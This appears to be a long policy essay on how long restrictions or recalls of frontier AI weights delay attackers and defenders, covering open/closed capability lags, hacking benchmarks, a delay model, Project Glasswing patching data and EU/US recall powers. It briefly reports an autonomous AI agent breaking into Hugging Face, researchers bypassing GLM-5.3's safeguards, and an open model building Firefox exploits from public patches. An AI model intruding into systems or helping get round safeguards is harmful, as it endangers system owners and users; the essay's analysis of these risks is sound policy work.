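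A regulator has the most control over the release of weights, provided that it acts beforehand. OpenFold's developers used AlphaFold 2's weights to make training data, and anyone could adapt Stable Diffusion once they had the files. Google DeepMind's terms now forbid people to train other models on AlphaFold 3's predictions, which removes a shortcut only for developers who respect the terms.

Restrictions can also encourage replication. Ramon and colleagues say that AlphaFold 3's limits on commercial use motivated others to develop open alternatives. A drug company that can't use the original will pay for a substitute or help to build one, and a recall would give every customer the same reason to do so. Similarly, Stable Diffusion attracted many users while DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list.

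The largest difference from language models may be the number of groups able to build a substitute, and a single government can do little about that. Four teams in two countries released substitutes for AlphaFold 3 within eight months. If a dozen groups worked independently and each needed four years on average, the first would finish after about four months. The US government could have asked Chai Discovery and MIT to wait, but Baidu's HelixFold3 would already have been available.

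## The lag between closed and open-weight models in 2026

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight language models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide partly because researchers used different tests and measured the lag from different starting points. Most of them measured the age of the closed model that today's open-weight model matches, but an official considering an order needs to know how long today's closed model will stay unmatched. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, offers some evidence of this. Within about five months, an open-weight model came close to it at writing attacks on known software flaws, but testers disagreed in the autumn about whether the open-weight model had caught up more broadly.

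### Estimates of general ability

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, it found in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged closed models by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). The gap had sometimes closed completely. In summer 2024, for example, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

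The average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. For each day, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. It used a lenient standard for "significantly", resampling the test results many times and treating the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raises the average to six months.

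The gap in points suggests a slightly longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the best closed score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes about seven months.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a shorter lag using a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, scored about as well as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Across all the models that had set a new open-weight record, the lag ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

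The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, found a longer one. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

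chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Fitting this to all the results gives each model a single ability score, even when the models didn't all take the same tests. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same approach and placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

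### The threshold method

*How far behind are open models* gives the longest estimates. It sets a series of score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches each threshold to when an open-weight model does. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one test, the pair is counted once.

They also dropped a threshold if an untested major model would probably have reached it first and changed the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the authors overruled some of them, each time to keep a result Opus had rejected. That left about 110 measurements, from which they calculated recent lags of eight to ten months on eight private tests and four to six months on nine public ones.

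The method has an acknowledged bias that can make the gap look longer than it is. The first model to reach a score has often had a lucky run, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

### Estimates for hacking

An official may care less about a model's general ability than about one dangerous skill, such as hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that usually require deep expertise. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

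On AISI's main simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

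The new range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but the gap in ability may not have narrowed, because closed models were improving faster. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

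At the older pace, a model six to ten months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the model behind it can. At the newer pace, a lead of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The comparison is rough because AISI didn't calculate the lag from task lengths, but it shows how the lag can shrink while the capability gap stays the same or grows.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported the result from Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. The top open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had announced in August, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

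| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subject areas | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Fixed scores on 17 tests | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
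| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a hacking index | 6–7 months |

### Looking back and looking forward

All of these figures look back from an open-weight model to an earlier closed one, while the value of an order depends on the forward lag. If C(t) is the best closed score at time t and O(t) the best open-weight score, the two lags solve different equations:

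looking back: C(t − b) = O(t)

looking forward: O(t + f) = C(t)

The two lags are equal if both scores rise steadily at the same pace. Otherwise, the forward lag depends on how fast open-weight models improve in future. An 8-point gap takes 9.6 months to close if they gain 10 points a year and 4.8 months if they gain 20. Estimates of their recent pace vary with the start date. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight score rose at about 13 points a year between December 2025 and April 2026, which implies a wait of seven months. Measured from July 2025, the pace was about eight points a year, which implies a wait of a year. The scores are uncertain by several points, so neither figure is a reliable forecast.

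Backward estimates can also measure the lag from different dates. Suppose that one closed model scores 50 in January, a better one scores 60 in May, and an open-weight model scores 52 in July. The threshold method gives a lag of six months, because the January model was the first to reach 50. The methods of Epoch AI and yaroslavvb give two months, because closed models first rose above 52 in May. An official who had considered withdrawing the January model would have needed the six-month figure. The lag for the May model is still unknown, but it exceeds two months.

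On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 reached 149.9 on April 7, 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 two weeks later. An order against GPT-5 on launch day could have kept its general level of ability out of downloadable models for about eight months, twice Epoch AI's average lag for that spring. Part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for treating two models as equal. The rest comes from Epoch AI starting its count later, since GPT-5 had been the best model for months before closed models clearly surpassed it.

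### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the measured lag can depend on whether a test is public. The model looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, but CAISI estimated a lag of eight months using tests it had committed to in advance. V4 Pro scored 97% on one math contest, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

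Private tests can favor closed models too. *How far behind are open models* notes that OpenAI funded one of the private math tests and has access to most of its problems. Testers send the questions from some other private tests to closed developers' servers. Any leak from these sources would inflate closed models' scores and make the lag look longer than it is.

The measured lag depends on the choice of tasks, even when nobody has seen the questions. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. SemiAnalysis argues against using one set of tests for every period, because each test reflects the time when it was made. Recent models all get nearly full marks on an old test, while models from 2023 score so low on a new one that their order is partly noise, a problem yaroslavvb acknowledges.

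The way testers run open-weight models can also introduce error. Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty setup can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running the DeepSeek and Z.AI models on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own scores. It still found lags of six to eight months, so poor hosting is unlikely to account for most of the gap. However, GLM-5.2's math scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out the instructions Z.AI recommends, which shows that small choices can matter.

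None of the estimates include unreleased models. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview before it announced the model in April, and lags measured from release dates leave out that period. Release dates for open-weight models can mislead in the same way, since their developers also have them before publication.

Many people can't run the models that set open-weight records on their own computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Someone limited to a home computer may wait much longer than the four months in Epoch AI's general estimate. Renting access removes most of that delay and is cheap. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about $85 with the Claude models used for comparison. But renting means giving up some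 secrecy to the hosting company.

### How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on April 7, 2026. The model could build working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, without human help. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, and the two models looked equal on several tests. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits.

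Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why GPT-5.5 seemed to catch up with Mythos Preview so quickly. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one defenders received. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. On Epoch AI's hacking index, which draws mainly on tests of exploit writing, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

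CAISI's results show that the closed-rival lag depends on the task. On ExploitBench, which asks models to attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. But GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66% on a set of security puzzles. The lag was therefore about two weeks for the puzzles and longer for writing exploits. OpenAI had largely caught up at writing exploits by mid-August at the latest. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that in Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

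Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, was the first open-weight model to come close on any of these measures. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten in April, so an official worried about any model that could finish such an attack at all would have put the open-weight lag at about three months.

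On average, however, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best closed models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they chose, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

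GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.AI announced it on August 14 and, according to KrASIA, planned to delay its public release by about two weeks for security checks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in the company's own tests, it narrowly beat Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on CyberGym. That result means little because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54%, well below Mythos 5's 78%. On ExploitGym, another exploit-writing test, it completed 130 tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

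Mythos Preview is the fairer comparison for measuring the lag from April. GLM-5.3 scored within three points of CAISI's result for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The two models are too close to separate on this test, because different testers produced the two scores and CAISI's own scores for GLM-5.2 differed by almost as much between two reports in July.

Anthropic agreed that the gap had closed. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their employer benefits if governments see a free competitor as dangerous, but they were also conceding that defenders' head start with Mythos Preview was over. A month later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the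 updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Barry's estimate suggests the opposite. It puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, roughly level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview. AISI and CAISI had already placed the older GLM-5.2 at about that level on hacking tasks, so the difference may come partly from Epoch AI's choice of tests.

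The evidence is consistent if GLM-5.3 can replace Mythos Preview for one part of an attack but is weaker at other parts. For writing exploits from known flaws, the open-weight lag was a little under five months if Z.AI published the weights on schedule. It was at most five and a half months either way, because CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by September 17. For overall hacking ability, Epoch AI's index still showed no open-weight match for Mythos Preview in mid-October, more than six months after April 7. Epoch AI had not published a newer estimate by late November.

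The earlier trend would have predicted both dates poorly. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the closed trend, so open-weight models following that trend six to seven months behind would have matched it 13 to 14 months after April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close on ExploitBench far sooner than that. AISI had warned in July that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

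## Whom a restriction delays and what defenders do with the time

A restriction delays some groups more than others. A state agency may find a substitute for a withheld model within weeks, while the volunteers who maintain a widely used program may have to wait until somebody publishes one. In Commey's model, these groups have separate rates, and a restriction can delay defenders more than the attackers it targets. Even defenders who get a model first still have to turn it into protection, which was the slow part in 2026. Seven months after Anthropic's Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws the company had reported to them.

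### Separate delays for attackers and defenders

The model has three groups of users. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the means to look for a substitute when a developer withholds the original. Most casual misusers don't, but their number grows as access gets easier. Defenders are the many maintainers and organizations that keep software secure, often with little money.

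Under a restriction, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Both rates are constant, as in the simplest delay formula, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D. Commey's baseline uses illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Attackers can be expected to be faster because an actor searches harder when access is worth more to it or when searching is easier for it.

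To compare the groups, the model adds up the time each one has the capability and counts later time for less, using a discount rate ρ. Access that begins at time T and never ends is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. If T is random with a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so a group's expected access is:

expected access = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

A group that holds the model from the first day gets the maximum access, 1/ρ. Under the restriction, a group gets λ/(λ + ρ) of that maximum, a share that rises with λ. Skilled attackers therefore get more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. In the baseline, where ρ is 0.35, skilled attackers get 73% of the maximum and defenders get 67%. Both would have had 100% if the developer had published the model, so the restriction reduces defenders' access more than attackers'.

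In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to a research model it had been testing. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The obstacle was a safeguard rather than a recall, but a defender with no substitute model would have been stuck either way. Commey points out that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from this incident how often such refusals happen or how much time defenders lose to them.

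### Why faster attackers don't settle the case for release

It would be easy to conclude that a developer should publish a model whenever skilled attackers are faster than defenders. The model doesn't support this, because it leaves out casual misusers so far. Suppose the developer publishes the weights and an official asks who is better off at a later date t. Anyone who would have found a substitute by then has gained nothing. If the model is worth q to a group, the group's expected gain is:

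gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

After one year, with the baseline rates and equal usefulness, skilled attackers gain 39% of the full capability from release, defenders gain 50%, and casual misusers, whose rate is close to zero, gain nearly all of it. Whether release is a net benefit depends on how much harm each group does or prevents with the model.

If a model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, releasing it can help attackers more even when they find substitutes four times as fast. In Commey's example, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, and the gains from release after one year are 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders.

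Permanence counts against release too. Because nobody can take back published weights, the model charges open release a one-time cost for losses that persist. In a simplified version, release becomes better than control once the attackers' rate passes a threshold:

λ* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

Here θ is how much worse release would be than control if skilled attackers had no other route to the capability, divided by all the harm those attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. Release is better than control once the attackers' average wait for a substitute falls below 34 months if θ is 0.5, or below four months if θ is 0.9. If θ is 1 or more, for example because casual misuse is severe, release is not justified however quickly attackers find a substitute.

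The argument for restriction is weakest when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then takes tools away from defenders without reducing the state's capability. Restriction can still be worthwhile, but only if the casual misuse and permanent losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

Removable safeguards can help for the same reason. Skilled attackers strip them from an open-weight model, but some casual misusers won't bother or won't know how. Under the baseline assumptions, safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and defenders lose 13% of the benefit. Real safeguards may deter less. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. But those are success rates for attempts, and deterrence also depends on how many people try.

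### The chance that selected defenders finish first

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders before publishing it. This defender-first window gives them a head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

Let μ be the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, so that they need 1/μ years on average. Let λ be the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability density for deployment at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have nothing by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives:

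chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

The formula gives the 11% chance in Commey's example, where defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4) and the window lasts one year (τ = 1). The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 98.9%. A longer window would barely raise the chance, because one side will almost certainly have finished by the end of the year.

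| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers need 3 months | Attackers need 6 months | Attackers need 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| 6 months | 33% | 49% | 63% |
| 1 month | 75% | 86% | 92% |

*Chance that selected defenders deploy protection in time, for a one-year window. Attackers' times are averages.*

In the 11% case, quadrupling the attackers' wait raises the chance to 26%, while quadrupling the defenders' speed raises it to 33%. Spending on patching can therefore help more than a stricter restriction, and it doesn't require holding back a foreign laboratory.

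Z.AI tried a short version of such a window in August 2026. It gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks before it published the weights, according to Axios. If attackers needed six months on average to find another source, partners who needed a month to deploy protection would have had a 36% chance of finishing in those two weeks, and partners who needed six months would have had a 7% chance. The delay also gave Z.AI time to strengthen its safeguards, a benefit that is not included in the formula.

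The formula treats protection as one event, but a large bank may be safe within days and a small town's water company may never be. It also leaves out faulty fixes and selected recipients who leak the model. On the other hand, it leaves out other defenders who find their own substitutes during the window.

### How the best policy changes with the assumptions

The full model compares four policies by adding up their benefits and subtracting harm and permanent losses. In the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores highest, slightly ahead of immediate open release with safeguards. That length is close to the model's two-year maximum, so Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

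A second exercise varies 13 inputs at once, including the speed of attackers and defenders, the amount of casual misuse and the benefits of openness. It tests 2,048 combinations, spread evenly over chosen ranges, and records which policy performs best in each.

| Policy | Share of settings it wins | What changes the share |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Rises from 27% to 60% as broad participation makes defense more productive |
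| Defender-first window, then release | 31.3% | Nearly a fifth of these wins are almost ties |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Rises from 2.5% to 38% as casual misuse increases |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | Falls from 11% to 2% as its extra permanent losses grow |

*Ranges compare the lowest quarter of an input's values with the highest.*

Attackers' speed matters, but other inputs matter at least as much. Controlled access comes out ahead in 25% of the settings where attackers are slowest relative to defenders and in 13% of those where they are fastest. The difference is larger for the benefits of openness, with controlled access ahead in 32% of the settings where those benefits are smallest and in 6.5% of those where they are largest.

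The 43.6% is the share of settings in which safeguarded release wins, not the probability that it is the right policy. The calculation weights all settings equally, including some that may be far from reality. The result also depends on the ranges, which Commey chose to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate from data. Controlled access wins in 8% of settings when the ranges are narrower. When they are wider, it wins in 32% and almost ties with safeguarded release.

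Real estimates would need data that nobody has collected, such as how long skilled attackers take to obtain a substitute by any route and how long defenders take to get from access to working protection. Reviewers also need to say which attackers they mean, because a single λ would average attackers as different as a state agency and a teenager. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that pre-release reviews routinely don't specify the attackers, and proposes describing them by six attributes, including technical skill, money and how long they are willing to work.

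### What Project Glasswing fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of a defender-first window. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to twelve major partners in April 2026 and later to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in the first weeks. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects, which other software often depends on.

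Outsiders can follow only the open-source part, through a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the dashboard's May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Cornelißen (2026) gives the November figures in *Glasswing*, an article on the German site KIberblick.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
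| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number reported and still unpatched grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these were reported recently, so there will have been little time to patch them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had criticized the first results, objecting that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic said it was following a software industry convention, under which whoever finds a flaw normally keeps it private for 90 days so that users have time to update.

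VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes, 217, with only 15 new ones since early September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. Cornelißen checked this against the dashboard. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's separate ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number is therefore the better measure of protection. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a reason to make a rival source look bad.

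Both numbers leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. These companies have large security teams, so they probably benefited most from the window. That would fit the earlier finding of *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that firms with access removed hidden flaws before attackers used them. The dashboard instead measures what the maintainers of open-source projects did.

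### Why patching is slow

Anthropic is limited by how many people can check what the model finds. By October 8 it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by November outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the candidates they examined. But they had examined only about one in six, and the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix.

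The next limit is how fast maintainers can design fixes. By May, several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up, according to the policy group Aspen Digital. Many reports also overstate the danger. An analysis that VulnCheck cites found that Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for a huge number of other products, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, by VulnCheck's count. Six more were minor, and nine still awaited assessment.

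More checking before a report goes out seems to help. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that verifies each finding and attaches a proof that maintainers can reproduce. The project reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. KIberblick has an interest in showing that its method works better, and nobody knows whether it would work for thousands of reports, since each check takes a person's time. Aspen Digital similarly wants governments to supply defenders with both models and people who can judge the results, because models alone produce "noise without signal".

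Attackers can use a flaw before maintainers fix it. According to a tracker cited by Aspen Digital, the first attack comes, on average, less than a day after a flaw is disclosed. For flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already exploited, the median time to a complete fix has risen from 32 days to 43. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but that can't easily explain such a large gap.

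A private report can also stop protecting users if someone else finds the same flaw. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, and argues that others are likely to find and fix unreported flaws. Some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated findings. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, cut the company's 90-day disclosure window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and responds to the growing chance that somebody else's AI will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers who already have a backlog, and if they miss it, the details may become public before a fix exists.

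So far attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Glasswing found. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly cataloged flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on only two. VulnCheck thinks this suggests the flaws were not very dangerous. The low count could equally mean that the window worked, since attackers have less chance to use a flaw that defenders patch early. It also excludes any attacks that nobody has noticed.

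### Fixes that reveal flaws

A fix can also help attackers if they see it before users have installed it. The time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines is called the patch gap. Open-source projects often publish the changed code before they ship the new version, so a skilled reader could always work out what was wrong. Working it out used to take expertise or access to a restricted model.

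Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that an open-weight model can now build working exploits from published security fixes, and no provider's safeguards stopped the team. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) covers all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each one, the team gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when that version came out. The fastest success took 12 hours. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including the work to build a test environment, and the figure of $1,000 for each attack leaves out most of that.

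Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on those too. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. The team reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on October 27, so the same approach should now be harder. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

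The experiment still changes the value of a defender-first window. Each fix that selected defenders make in public code gives anyone with a capable model a hint about the flaw. Firms that update at once are safer, but those that update after a month may be in more danger than before. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but if a fix becomes public just after one update and an exploit takes two days to develop, users could be exposed for the five days until the next. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to ship them faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument from the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents are making the traditional secrecy period less effective.

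Restricting Mythos Preview for longer wouldn't have closed the patch gap, because GLM-5.3 was already available to download. A restriction would have helped only in the months before GLM-5.3 became available.

### The dispute over open models in autumn 2026

In October 2026, soon called "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws became public, including some in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, and GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. Security teams were under strain, and the crypto exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that publishing fixes was only the first step, and that the volunteers behind such software need steady funding.

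A few weeks before the wave, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which had reached roughly the same capability and whose weights had been public for over a month with little sign of unusual harm. Lambert expected a leak to bring more incidents and be bad for society, but thought it would speed up an existing trend without causing a sudden jump in danger.

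Critics replied that people worried about AI had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert (2026) responded in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* by collecting what those people had said in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had warned of "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had written that the consequences if such capabilities spread "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert considers closer to the truth. Only Wiblin's statement is clearly as strong as Lambert's original complaint suggested, and it was about attackers getting the model before anyone had time to prepare.

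After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and accepted that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive period of repairs across the industry. Lambert now gives more credit to those who had predicted a new era of instability, but also notes that an attacker with a working exploit still has to reach victims and use the access to cause harm.

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives a reason to doubt that this protects people much. Criminals already have a market that supplies the other steps, and a model they can run privately could help with many of them without a provider watching. On this view, the most capable model matters less than the best one attackers can use unobserved. Fasano and colleagues likewise judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they accept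 that defenders benefit too. Z.AI's argument for publishing, according to Baptista and Chen, was that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, instead of a limited number of companies controlling them.

The disclosures don't settle the dispute, because defenders often find the flaws that are disclosed. More than 93,000 flaws entered the public catalog between January and early November, and a rise in that number could come from attackers, from defenders with better tools, or from both. Harm also takes time to appear, since intruders try to stay hidden.

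Defenders' extra time to prepare is another reason GLM-5.3's release is a poor test of what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had been released in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, Glasswing's partners had been looking for flaws for more than four months, and everyone else had read the warnings. If little went wrong in September, that may be because open weights of this kind are tolerable, as Lambert's argument requires, or because defenders used the delay, as the case for having restricted Mythos Preview requires. GLM-5.3 also scored lower than Mythos Preview on Barry's index of overall hacking ability, so an open Mythos Preview might have been more dangerous even with the same preparation.

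## Recalls and the US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The European Commission can order a leading AI model off the EU market, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to similar effect against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither body has to first show that people can't get the same capability elsewhere. In the June case, the ability that started the dispute was available elsewhere. But the two models also had stronger abilities that no rival was known to match, and the order could have delayed access to those by up to 18 days.

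### Who can order a recall

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which allows it to request a recall of a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". It can request safety measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is the harsher step. Although the article calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

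The Commission's AI Office can gather evidence by appointing independent experts and demanding access to the model and its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office may open a dialogue with the provider before requesting access, and the Commission can close the case if the provider offers safety commitments, which then become binding. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product enforcement. Under those rules, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. An ordinary recall would therefore use up at least two weeks of the replication lag.

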